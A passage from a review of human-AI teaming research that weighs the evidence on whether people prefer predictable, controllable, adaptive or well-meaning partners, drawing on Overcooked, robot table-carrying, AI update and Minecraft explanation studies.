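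Lapses were easy to recognize. When three coders sorted the participants' written comments by type of error, they agreed most often on lapses and linked them mainly to the right agent. Yet this agent had the lowest average trust and the highest average rating for being deceptive, although neither difference from the other faulty agents was large. Players may have disliked being unable to predict when the agent would stop next, even though they could tell immediately when it had stopped.

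### Guidance that never changes, and robots that surprise

*For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot* (Ivanova, Carboni and colleagues, 2020) compared fixed and reactive partners in a physical task. In the study, 44 people tracked a moving target by bending one wrist while a motorized handle pulled the wrist, like a spring, toward a partner's position. The partner was another participant behind a curtain, a robot that estimated the person's movements and reacted to them, or fixed guidance that followed the target.

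People rated the fixed guidance as the most predictable partner and ranked it highest. They preferred it to the human partner (p < 0.0001), but its lead over the reactive robot was not significant (p = 0.084). The fixed guidance was also the best possible helper, because it always pulled toward the right position. With a stiff connection it reduced people's errors, and they used less energy with it than with either of the other partners. People's rankings were much more closely associated with how much assistance they felt they got (0.91) than with how predictable they found the partner (0.51).

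The comparison between the reactive robot and the human partner is more informative, because participants couldn't reliably tell which was which and deviated from the target in much the same way with both. They still found the robot more predictable and more helpful, and preferred it (p = 0.006). Here, a partner that responded to the person was also the more predictable one. But the robot also moved more smoothly and resisted less, so Ivanova and colleagues can't attribute the preference to predictability alone.

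Research on social robots suggests that people can enjoy a partner more while having less confidence in it. In an experiment with 23 people, Mubin and Bartneck found in *Do as I say* (2015) that participants were more patient with a predictable robot. They also note that people tend to think of predictable behavior as reliable but boring. The review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) cites several studies in which unpredictable robots were more engaging. In one, by Ragni and colleagues, participants rated a faulty robot worse than one without errors but enjoyed interacting with it more.

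These results probably don't carry over to teammates in a scored game. According to the review, the robots' errors were harmless and mattered little to the participants. A harmless mistake by a robot is easier to laugh at than a partner discarding a card you needed. The studies are still a reason to measure trust and enjoyment separately.

### One agent with adjustable habits

McDonald and Gonzalez found a way to change what people know about a partner, or how much say they have over it, while using the same trained agent throughout. Their method, Behavior Shaping, trains a single network to play Overcooked in many different styles. At the start of each training game, the program randomly draws a weight ω for each of several behaviors. The network sees its weights along with the kitchen, and its reward at each step is

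r′ = R(s, a) + Σₖ ψₖ(s, a | ωₖ),

where R is the ordinary team reward for the players' actions a in state s, and ψₖ is an extra reward or penalty for behavior k that depends on the weight ωₖ. The behaviors are delivering a soup, putting an onion in a pot and plating a soup. Each time the agent does one of these, it gets the corresponding weight as a reward. The ordinary reward is 1 for each soup the team delivers, no matter who delivers it.

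If the weight for delivering is −1, an agent gets 1 − 1 = 0 for delivering a soup itself but 1 when its partner delivers it. It learns to leave deliveries to its partner when given that weight. With a weight of +1, its own deliveries are worth 2, so it learns to make them. The onion weight has a stronger effect because each soup takes three onions. At −1, an agent that fills a pot alone loses 3 points to make a soup worth 1.

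The random weights expose the agent to partners with many different habits during training, which should make it better with unfamiliar partners. After training, a person can also set the weights by hand. In the experiments, the available values were −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") and 1 ("Encourage").

The first experiment tested whether the Behavior Shaping agent was a good partner. Fifty-nine people compared it with an ordinary self-play agent in the five standard kitchens. All the weights were 0, and the players didn't know about them. In four of the kitchens, teams delivered more soup with the Behavior Shaping agent and most players preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one chef does all three of the weighted jobs, so varying the weights gave the other chef little useful practice.

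As in the other Overcooked studies, preference followed the score.

### Knowing a partner's habits without controlling them

The second experiment comes closer to separating predictability from the score. Each of its 116 participants played in two of the five kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds under each of three conditions:

- With a controllable partner, the player chose the settings before each round. One control covered onions and the other covered plating and delivery.
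- With a fixed partner, the program picked the settings at random. The player could see them but not change them.
- With a hidden partner, the program also picked the settings at random, but the player didn't see them.

The fixed and hidden partners kept their settings from round to round, and the program never discouraged both jobs at once. Players earned a bonus for every soup. After each round, they rated on a 21-step scale how much they agreed that the partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with.

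The difference between the fixed and hidden partners is what matters for predictability. The agent was the same and its settings came from the same random process, so the main difference was whether the player knew them. McDonald and Gonzalez estimated the effect on ratings with a regression that holds constant the team score, the kitchen and the settings:

| Difference | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
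|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner compared with hidden partner | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Controllable partner compared with hidden partner | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each additional soup delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Showing people the settings made the partner seem considerably more predictable, by about as much as two extra soups did, but made almost no difference to how much they enjoyed working with it. The estimated effect on enjoyment was 0.18, with a standard error of 0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.63. Even the top of that range is only about half the effect of a single soup, so the study's small size doesn't explain why it didn't find a large effect.

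The result is evidence against the weaker claim that people prefer the more predictable partner when scores are equal. If people enjoyed predictability for its own sake, a clear increase in it should have raised their enjoyment more than it did.

This experiment may not be decisive, because it changed what people knew about the agent rather than how the agent behaved. Showing a setting is more like giving a very short explanation than making the agent's movements more regular. A player who reads "Onions in Pot: Encourage" may call the partner predictable because of the label, without being any better at guessing its next step. The settings also don't show which route the agent will take or whether it will get in the way, and these may be the surprises that annoy people most.

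Holding the score constant could also hide part of the benefit. If knowing the settings helped players deliver more soup, and they enjoyed the round more as a result, the regression would attribute that enjoyment to the score. Controlling for the score is the right way to test whether people like predictability apart from its results, but it would understate what a designer gains by showing the settings.

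Another result from the experiment is more favorable to predictability. In rounds where players could see the settings, they rated how well the partner had followed them. With a fixed partner, each additional point on that scale went with 0.57 more points of enjoyment, again at the same score. With a controllable partner, the increase was 0.16 points larger. People evidently mind more when a partner ignores settings they chose themselves. But each player gave both ratings right after the round, so someone annoyed with the partner for another reason might well have marked it down on both.

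### The preference for control

Players did enjoy having control. The controllable partner added 1.39 points of enjoyment over the hidden one, slightly more than the effect of one extra soup. Players could choose their kind of partner for a tenth round in each kitchen, and the researchers' model predicts that most would choose the controllable one in every kitchen. The researchers report no test of whether players chose the fixed partner more often than the hidden one, which would be a more direct test of predictability.

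Predictability doesn't explain why people preferred the controllable partner. McDonald and Gonzalez also compared it directly with the fixed partner, adjusting for how well each seemed to follow its settings. People rated the two almost equally predictable (a difference of 0.01), but they rated the controllable partner 0.94 points higher for effectiveness and 0.83 points higher for enjoyment.

It is harder to tell whether people liked choosing the settings or just liked getting the partner they wanted. Someone who enjoys delivering soup can tell a controllable partner to handle the onions, while a fixed partner may be set to make all the deliveries. The regression adjusts for the average effect of each setting, but not for whether the setting suited the individual player. Researchers could test this by asking all players which settings they want, giving them those settings, and telling half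 of them that the computer picked the settings at random. If both groups were equally happy, that would mean players care about how well the partner suits them rather than about choosing it.

### Why did players choose narrow roles for their partners?

McDonald and Gonzalez also checked whether the settings people chose for the last round showed a preference for predictability. In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings had scored as well or better on average. The researchers reason that an agent with one job has less varied behavior, and so lower entropy, than an agent with two. They take these choices as some indication that people value predictability over results.

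People may have made these choices because they wanted to divide the work, which is a simpler explanation than the strong form of the claim, that they give up points for a predictable partner. If the partner handles the onions, the player can plate and deliver the soup, and neither has to keep checking what the other is about to do. People might want this division of labor because it is efficient, it keeps the two chefs out of each other's way, or they like having a job of their own. One of Strouse and colleagues' players liked fixed roles for a similar reason.

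Division of labor explains players' choices in the other two kitchens at least as well as predictability does. In Forced Coordination, where the player can only pass supplies to the agent and the agent has to do everything else, the vast majority of players encouraged it to do both jobs. That is the obvious way to divide the work, but it is the opposite of narrowing the agent to one job. In Counter Circuit, players were split between encouraging both jobs and having the agent concentrate on onions, which doesn't clearly favor either explanation.

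Players also probably didn't know they were giving up points. Two controls with three values each make nine combinations. Before the last round, a player had spent only three rounds with a controllable partner and three with a fixed one, so they had tried at most four combinations with the settings visible. The researchers could see which settings scored best because they had everyone's results. A player trying to earn the largest bonus could easily have chosen a narrow role because it seemed like a sensible plan.

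The regression is another reason to doubt the researchers' interpretation. If people cared enough about predictability to give up soup for it, they should also have enjoyed the fixed partner noticeably more than the hidden one.

A better test would offer players two partners with the same job. Both would only bring onions, but one would always use the same route and pot, while the other would vary them. If the less predictable partner delivered slightly more and players still chose the predictable one after seeing both scores, that would support the strong form much better than the choice of roles does.

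### The same partner at human speed

People may also find a partner hard to anticipate just because it is too fast. Many game-playing agents can act on every frame, so a person may not have time to see what they are doing, let alone plan around it. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this by slowing down an Overcooked agent without changing its policy.

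In the first study, 91 people played 20 rounds with an ordinary self-play agent at its full speed of one action per frame. In the second, 85 other people played with the same agent, but it waited between actions for intervals sampled from human players. Sixty-two pairs of people also played together, and the agent played with a copy of itself at each speed.

Roessling and colleagues compared each human-AI team with the better of the two unmixed teams, human-human or AI-AI. The ratio of the mixed team's score to the better unmixed team's was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed, so the mixed teams did worse in both studies. Slowing the agent also lowered the better unmixed team's score, which raises the ratio even if the mixed team does no better. At full speed, two copies of the agent easily outscored two humans, while at human speed the two kinds of team did about equally well. They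 conclude that the slower pace did not improve the team's overall performance.

The difference was in how the teams divided the work. At full speed, the humans did more than the agent at every job. At human speed, the agent focused more on putting onions in pots, and the humans did more of the plating and delivery. Nobody had set the agent to prefer onions, so people and agents can arrive at this division without any controls. That makes it a little more likely that the players in McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment were choosing a natural way to share the work when they gave the agent a single job.

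The participants also answered a questionnaire about their teammate's effectiveness, contribution and behavior, but Roessling and colleagues report no ratings from it. The study therefore can't show whether people liked the slower agent more or found it easier to predict. The agent's training may also explain some of the difference. It had practiced only with partners that acted as often as it did, so at full speed it may have been poorly prepared for a human, who would have been an unusually slow partner.

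## When does adapting to the human help, and when does it make a partner harder to work with?

*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as a process in which at least two parties change their behavior or mental models at the same time. A person who keeps bumping into a partner will usually try something different, but if the partner changes course at the same moment, they can collide again, like two pedestrians who both step to the same side. A responsive partner can therefore be worse than a fixed one, depending on how readily the human changes.

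### Two players in a ring corridor

Suppose a human and an agent carry onions around a corridor one square wide, and both have to walk in the same direction. When they meet head-on, each one reverses with probability q, without knowing what the other will do. They stay blocked if neither reverses, and if both do, they walk off in opposite directions and meet again on the far side. They end up walking in the same direction only if exactly one reverses, which has probability 2q(1 − q).

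At q = 0.9 this probability is 0.18, so the mismatch lasts about 5.6 rounds on average. If the agent never reverses and the human still does so 90% of the time, the average falls to 1.1 rounds. But if the human never reverses, the mismatch lasts forever with a fixed agent and an average of 1.1 rounds with the responsive agent.

| | Agent never reverses | Agent reverses 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
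| Human reverses 90% of the time | 1.1 rounds | 5.6 rounds |
| Human never reverses | Never ends | 1.1 rounds |

More generally, if the human reverses with probability h and the agent with probability a, the chance of ending the mismatch in a given round is

h(1 − a) + a(1 − h) = h + a(1 − 2h).

Making the agent more responsive helps if h is below one half and hurts if h is above it. If the human's h is known, the best agent either always reverses or never does.

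An agent that meets a stranger doesn't know h. Suppose half of all people reverse 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A fixed agent needs 1.1 rounds with the first group and 10 with the second, for an average of 5.6. An agent that always reverses has the same average, with the groups swapped. An agent that holds its direction in the first round, reverses in the second if the way is still blocked, and keeps alternating needs about 1.6 rounds on average. It gives people who usually reverse a chance to do so, then gives way to those who usually don't.

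The example leaves out learning. A real person might notice the alternation and adjust to it, or get tired of always being the one who turns around.

### A robot that estimates whether its partner will give way

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, built a robot that works similarly to the alternating agent. In their simulated task, a person and the robot HERB carry a table through a door. HERB can go through facing the door, which gives its sensor a better view, or facing away from it. At each step both choose which way to turn the table, and it moves only if they agree.

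The robot assumes that a person who has seen its plan will switch to it with probability α, their adaptability, and will otherwise insist on their own plan. It starts by treating five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 0.5. Ignoring a small allowance for random moves, Bayes' rule lowers that estimate to 0.25 after the person insists once and to 0.17 after they insist again. The robot uses a planning algorithm to weigh the benefit of the better plan against the time lost in disagreement. In practice, it began with its own plan and switched to the person's once it was confident that they wouldn't switch.

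The researchers tested this robot online with 69 people, who clicked buttons and watched video clips of the table turning. Each person worked with one of three versions. One estimated how adaptable the person was, one always kept to its own plan, and one learned the person's preference in a training round where they swapped roles, then followed it. The instructions nudged people toward the plan that was worse for the robot, and the researchers excluded anyone who preferred the robot's plan from the start.

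Of the people who worked with the estimating robot, 57% ended up using the better plan, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference (p = 0.036). Participants rated the estimating robot no less trustworthy than the one that had learned their preference. They rated it more trustworthy than the fixed robot, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and their answers about satisfaction showed no clear difference between those two robots.

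The comparison put the fixed robot at a disadvantage because everyone in the sample wanted the opposite of what it did. It shows that a fixed partner can lose trust by overriding people's preferences, but not that people distrust one whose habits suit them or at least don't bother them, such as the MEP agent that always walked counterclockwise in Coordination Ring.

A second experiment shows the same trade-off with a robot arm that a person steers by joystick toward one of two bottles. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that the robot may have information the person lacks, for example that one bottle is heavier and should go into the bin first. According to *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), people trusted the robot most when it simply followed them, but those teams performed worst.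 A robot that always went to the better bottle performed best by definition, but people trusted it less. The estimating robot outperformed the one that followed, and people did not trust it significantly less. They also trusted it more than the robot that always went to the better bottle.

### When both change at once

The corridor problem also occurred with real people. In a pilot study of the table task with 30 participants, Nikolaidis and colleagues used a version of the robot that assumed people react only to the previous step. In 23% of the samples, human and robot switched back and forth between the two plans, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied. It happened like this:

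1. The human and the robot turn the table in opposite directions.
2. The robot gives way and adopts the human's direction. At the same moment, the human adopts the robot's.
3. The human goes back to their original direction. Because the robot turned that way a moment ago, it concludes that the human is following it and must be flexible.
4. The robot insists on its own plan, and the human, who is actually not flexible, keeps insisting too.

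The researchers solved this by having the robot consider the last three steps, which let it recognize that the person had returned to their own plan. So an agent can make the problem worse by reacting to a person's latest move before it knows what the move means.

A partner that gives way also changes what people do next time. In a follow-up with 43 people, those who had refused to adapt trusted the robot more after it gave way to them, and they also became more confident in their own ability. Only 13% of them switched to its plan in the second part, although the researchers had expected the added trust to make them more willing to follow the robot.

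Another 58 people carried the table with the robot and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway. Even among those who had followed the robot's plan, only half gave way this time. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

Some people may be more stubborn than others, and behavior in the first task only weakly predicted behavior in the second. But comments like this one suggest that people also learned from the robot's behavior. In the corridor example, this amounts to lowering h, because each time the agent gives way, the human has less reason to give way next time. That is harmless if the human's plan is good, but otherwise the team keeps using a worse plan that the human has learned to insist on.

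### Updates that break what people have learned

A partner can also change because its developers replace it with a better version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor knows that its advice about elderly patients is reliable. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors are now among elderly patients. The doctor continues to trust the advice about these patients even though it has become less reliable.

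To test the effect of updates, the researchers had online workers play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Marvin judged whether objects were defective, and players either accepted its answer or pressed a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, for example all blue squares.

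Marvin was right 80% of the time at first and 85% after an update halfway through the 150 objects. For one group, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These teams did better than teams without an update. For another group, the update introduced a new kind of error, and these teams did worse than teams without an update. Their performance fell while they learned the new pattern, then stabilized.

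The payoffs explain much of this. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object on average before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the improvement is worth at most 15 cents, which is less than what a player loses by accepting one wrong answer. The experiment shows that a more accurate partner can make a team worse, but not that this is likely when mistakes do little harm or people have a long time to relearn.

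Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right),

where h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one. A score of 1 means no new errors. If all of Marvin's errors after the update were new, the two versions would agree correctly on 65 of every 100 objects, and compatibility would be 65/80, or 0.81.

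An update with a high compatibility score can still cause serious problems for a particular user. If the doctor's updated system makes two errors per 100 patients and both are new, its compatibility is still 93/95, or about 0.98. The researchers therefore also define local compatibility, which requires the new version to be right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right. Like predictability, local compatibility depends on the person's expectations as well as on the system.

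Ordinary training doesn't reliably preserve compatibility. The researchers trained pairs of classifiers to predict repeat offenses, deaths in the hospital and unpaid loans. They trained the first in each pair on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second was always better, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Real updates may often be more compatible than this, since few developers start with a system trained on so few examples.

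The remedy is to penalize new errors more heavily during training. The researchers minimize

L + λD,

where L is the usual training loss and D is the same loss counted only on examples that the old version got right. A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. In their tests, the first gains in compatibility cost little accuracy, while further gains cost more.

It is less clear whether a new version should also repeat the old one's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues treat copied errors as an unwanted side effect of training a new version to imitate the old one. *MUSCLE* (2024), which proposes a way to update language models, argues instead that users may have learned to work around a model's mistakes, so different mistakes can frustrate them even if the model is no less accurate. This fits the missile game, in which players could correct an agent that always missed in the same direction.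 But copying mistakes is worthwhile only if people can recognize and correct them, and even then a right answer would usually be better.

Language models show the same kind of regression. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates left behavior stable or improved it, but performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state. For example, one small update made GPT-4o 48% less likely on average to produce text easy to skim. Users rely on these features without having asked for them, so they may not think to check them after an update.

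Developers can't easily warn users which answers will get worse after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tests signals such as the new model's confidence and how much its behavior differs from the old model's. A reliable signal would let developers send risky questions to a human or the old model, but as the title indicates, none worked universally. Both language model studies measured the models' answers, not how much the changes disrupted people's work.

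*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for a user's difficulty in understanding how an update has changed a system. It argues that this difficulty slows relearning, and that some users may defer to the new version just because it is new. The same concern applies to an agent that adapts during use, because to the user each unexplained change in its behavior is like a small update.

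### Recent Overcooked agents that adapt

Three recent agents adapt to the human in different ways, and people did well with all of them. The first was trained specifically for partners that adapt back. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, used a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each of which needs one ingredient from each player. The players succeed only if they settle on the same recipe. Training has three levels:

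1. The researchers write simple agents that each stick to one recipe.
2. They train a second set of agents with these fixed partners. The new agents learn to wait, see which recipe their partner has chosen, and follow.
3. They freeze the second set and train the final agent with it. Because its partners tend to wait, the final agent learns to choose first.

No two agents learn at the same time, which makes it harder for them to develop a private code. In simulations, the final agent committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of episodes, and the partner then usually followed. Agents from other training methods committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes, and Biswas and colleagues link this lower rate to deadlocks in which neither player took the lead. These other agents succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners but only 35% to 56% of the time with partners that adapted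 to them, so preparing for many kinds of fixed partner is evidently not enough to work well with adaptive ones.

The researchers then had 25 people play two rounds of five short episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, another adaptive agent. Teams completed 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Participants answered these questions on a seven-point scale:

| Question or statement | PACE | NestRL |
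|---|---|---|
| How rushed did you feel? | 6.64 | 4.92 |
| How hard did you have to work? | 6.78 | 5.60 |
| How insecure, discouraged or irritated did you feel? | 6.24 | 4.32 |
| How successful was the team? | 3.60 | 5.48 |
| The agent adapted to coordinate with me | 2.56 | 4.42 |
| The agent contributed proactively | 2.92 | 4.24 (not significant) |

People rated NestRL higher for adaptation even though it had learned to lead. They may call a partner adaptive when they quickly agree on a plan, regardless of who adjusted. But Biswas and colleagues don't report who chose the recipe in the games with people, so NestRL may have followed more often in those games.

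Over the five episodes of a round, teams also improved with NestRL but not with PACE. The researchers attribute this to the agent adapting, but the humans could have been learning too. The study didn't include a fixed partner, so it can't separate the two explanations or show whether a fixed partner would have done as well.

The second agent, TALENTS, from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), tries to identify the human's strategy during play. The researchers use a neural network to sort recorded games into types of strategy, then train the agent to work with each type. In a new game, the agent uses each type to predict the partner's next action. It gives more weight to the types whose predictions were accurate and responds to the type with the highest weight.

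People can change strategy in the middle of a game, so after each update the agent also spreads a small share of the total weight equally across all types. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two types, and that type A gives each of the partner's actions a probability of 0.8 while type B gives it 0.2. After 50 such actions, the agent is almost certain the partner is type A. If the partner then switches to B, an agent that doesn't spread weight needs another 50 actions just to consider the types equally likely. If it spreads 5% of the weight at every step, B becomes the more likely type after three actions. Spreading more would make the agent react even faster, but also make it more likely to misread one odd move as a new strategy, much like the robot that considered only the previous step.

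The researchers had 119 people play one four-minute round with each of three agents: TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained in the ordinary way with a varied population. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with the other two. The paper says TALENTS also had better subjective ratings than both, but it reports significant differences in fluency and trust only between TALENTS and the third agent. The evidence that people liked TALENTS more than GAMMA is therefore weaker than the evidence that they scored higher with it.

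Adaptation also helped less in Forced Coordination, a kitchen whose layout determines who does what and so leaves less to adapt to. In tests with AI partners there, TALENTS did worse than the ordinary agent. The researchers suspect that TALENTS was less skilled at the task itself because it had trained with many weak partners, with whom the team rarely earned a reward in that kitchen.

The third agent adapts from one game to the next. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on games in which one agent had unusual preferences and the other had learned the best response to them. The transformer takes as input up to five recent games with its current partner and predicts what the best-responding agent would do now. Its weights stay fixed during play, but its behavior changes as it is given more games.

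Thirty-six people played eight consecutive rounds of Coordination Ring with each of four agents. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with MEP, the next best. Eighteen chose CooT as their best partner, and eight chose MEP. CooT's average rating for adaptivity was only slightly higher than MEP's (3.1 versus 2.9), so visible adaptation probably doesn't explain most of the preference.

In an earlier study using the same kitchen, MEP's fixed route helped it beat COLE. The MEP agents in the two studies were trained separately, so the results aren't directly comparable. But COLE's route varied with the state of the kitchen, while CooT could use what it had seen the person do in earlier rounds. An agent that varies its route without regard to its partner's habits is harder to predict and lacks the main benefit of adaptation.

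### Conditions that favor a fixed or an adaptive partner

Of the conditions that affect whether adapting helps, the human's flexibility has the clearest evidence. In the table and hallway experiments, between 47% and 57% of people adapted to the estimating robot in their first task. About half of them would therefore have resisted a fixed agent, while an agent that always gave way would have missed the chance to lead the other half to a better plan. The case for adapting is stronger when people's habits are firmer, as is probably true of experienced Hanabi players, who have settled conventions.

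An agent's speed of adaptation matters relative to the human's. If an agent changes between games, as CooT does, the person has a fairly stable partner to learn about during each game. When Wang and colleagues switched CooT's partner in simulations for one with different preferences, CooT took one to six games to recover. That would be too slow for a player who changes strategy every minute. TALENTS can respond within a game, but it has to distinguish a lasting change of strategy from a passing one. None of these experiments varied only the agent's speed of adaptation, so there is no good estimate of how fast is too fast for people.

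Adaptive partners are also easier to work with when people can see them adapt. When a chef turns around in a corridor, the other player sees it at once, and in the table task people got a message saying that they and the robot had chosen different directions. The doctor with the updated system gets no such sign until a patient comes back. An agent whose changes are hard to see should probably change less often, or tell people when it does. Players rated Zhang and colleagues' CECP agent both the most adaptive partner and the least frustrating, which suggests that visible adaptation doesn't have to be a burden.

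A longer relationship gives an adaptive agent more time to learn. CooT's scores with simulated partners rose over about the first 15 games. In a single short game, adapting may gain little, and a simple fixed habit that the person can pick up in one lap may help more. But a long relationship also gives the human more time to learn a fixed partner's habits, and makes a sudden change more disruptive. In the game with Marvin, a player who accepts three wrong answers while relearning loses 48 cents. If the better version gains 0.2 cents per object, it would need at least 240 objects to make up that loss.

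## What do understanding, trust and perceived goodwill add beyond the score?

People can have different opinions of two partners that earn the team the same score. Besides predictability and control, they may care whether a partner seems to mean well and whether they understand and trust it. The evidence is strongest for goodwill, but it comes from a game in which a partner can harm the player.

### Goodwill in a game with something to steal

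McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used a game called Coins, in which an agent can gain at its partner's expense. That isn't possible in Hanabi or Overcooked, where both players get the same reward. In Coins, two players of different colors walk around a small room where coins of both colors appear at random. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Each player gains in the short term by taking every coin within reach, but their combined score is highest if they take only coins of their own color.

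The researchers trained agents by self-play to maximize

U = r₁ cos θ + r₂ sin θ,

where r₁ is the agent's own reward, r₂ is its partner's, and the angle θ sets how much weight the partner's reward gets. At θ = 0°, only the agent's own points count, so taking a partner's coin is worth 1. At θ = 45°, both players' points count equally. The same coin is then worth 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71, and the agent learns to leave it alone. The researchers also made a "trembling" version of each agent, which on each step had a 50% chance of making a random move instead of its own choice. That gave them four agents: selfish or prosocial, steady or trembling.

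This experiment would not work in standard Overcooked, because r₁ and r₂ are always equal there. U would be the team reward multiplied by a constant, so the selfish and prosocial agents would have the same goal.

In the first two studies, people played twelve one-minute rounds with the four agents and said after every second round which of the last two they preferred. In the third, each person played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The second and third studies added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. Players' bonuses depended on their points.

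After each round, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was. The first two ratings made up a warmth score and the other two a competence score. The prosocial agents seemed much warmer than the selfish ones, with averages of 2.52 and 0.75 in the first study, apparently on a scale from 0 to 4. McKee and colleagues then tested how well these judgments and the player's own points predicted preferences:

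| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Choice | Which of two agents they preferred | Which of two agents they preferred | Play again with the agent, or alone |
| Fit using points only (R²) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Fit using warmth and competence only (R²) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Odds ratio for warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Odds ratio for points | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
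| Odds ratio for competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | Not significant |

The odds ratios come from models that include all three predictors, and each is for a change of one standard deviation. In the third study, if someone is otherwise equally likely to play again with the agent or alone, seeing the agent as one standard deviation warmer raises the chance of playing with it to about 69%, while earning one standard deviation more points raises it to about 60%. So warmth predicted preference beyond the points earned, even when people made a real choice. But that choice was between playing with one agent and playing alone, not between a warm agent and a higher-scoring one.

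It is less clear that people valued goodwill apart from what it earned them. The screen showed the last three coins collected but no running score, so players had to estimate how well they were doing, and one minute with randomly appearing coins is a noisy sample. An agent that has just walked past three of a player's coins will probably do so again, so its apparent good intentions help predict future earnings. A player who cared only about money would therefore also have reason to choose the warm partner. The ratings and choices also came from the same person moments apart, so general annoyance could have affected both.

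Still, participants did get annoyed. One wrote about a selfish agent, "They were being hateful and mean to me." Some people felt guilty for taking advantage of prosocial agents.

In the first two studies, people liked a partner less the more competent it seemed when warmth and points were equal, which surprised the researchers. They also preferred the trembling selfish agent to the steady one, even though half of its moves were likely to be random. The obvious reason is that the trembling agent was worse at taking their coins. Predictability is worth little to players when the partner predictably acts against them.

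These results may not apply to a game with a shared score, where a skilled partner is always useful. But people can see indifference in a partner's moves even when they share a goal. The Hanabi player who complained that Other-Play threw away hinted cards may have felt ignored as well as unlucky. Researchers could easily test this by asking Hanabi players to rate their partner's warmth.

### The same Minecraft partner with and without explanations

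To isolate the effect of understanding, researchers must keep the partner's behavior the same and vary how much people learn about it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, did this in the building game Minecraft. A person and a rule-based agent worked together on a house made of 89 pieces. The agent could gather materials and craft parts, but only the person could build.

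The agent chose its actions with small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. The researchers compared three displays: no explanation, a short phrase giving the agent's current status, and the full tree with the active branch highlighted.

In their first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the game disappeared and they answered questions about what was happening, how the agent made decisions and what it would do next, the last of which directly measures predictability. Explanations made no significant difference to whether people knew what was happening, since people could already see both players' views. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the agent made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions compared with no explanation (p < 0.05).

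In the second experiment, 30 people built the house once with each display. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, and the researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they built alone. Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation, but the tree didn't help them. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one (p < 0.05). They were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing, which fits the researchers' view that reading it distracted them from building.

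People rated the partner with the tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the same partner without an explanation. These ratings combine experts and novices, but Paleja and colleagues report that the two groups' opinions were similar. So experts seem to have liked the explanations even though they built more slowly with them.

This result is better evidence that understanding makes people like a partner than McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked experiment, in which seeing an agent's settings barely changed enjoyment. But in the decision-tree study, the researchers had told participants that they would play with three different agents, so someone who saw a decision tree light up on the screen may just have concluded that this agent was more advanced. To rule that out, the study would have needed an equally elaborate display with no useful information.

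The paper's results section reports significantly higher trust in the partner with the tree only among the 15 people who saw the simpler version of the display, without the agent's guess about them. The discussion overstates this result by extending it to all users.

### Decision trees that players could edit

The Minecraft agent followed hand-written rules. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, trained a readable Overcooked partner by reinforcement learning instead. Its policy is a decision tree, built roughly as follows:

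1. The researchers start with a large tree. Each branching point computes y = 1/(1 + exp(−α(w·x − b))), where x describes the kitchen and the learned numbers w and b determine which way to go. Because y changes smoothly, training can adjust the tree a little at a time.
2. The method reduces each branching point to one feature of the kitchen and a yes-or-no answer, so that a person can read it.
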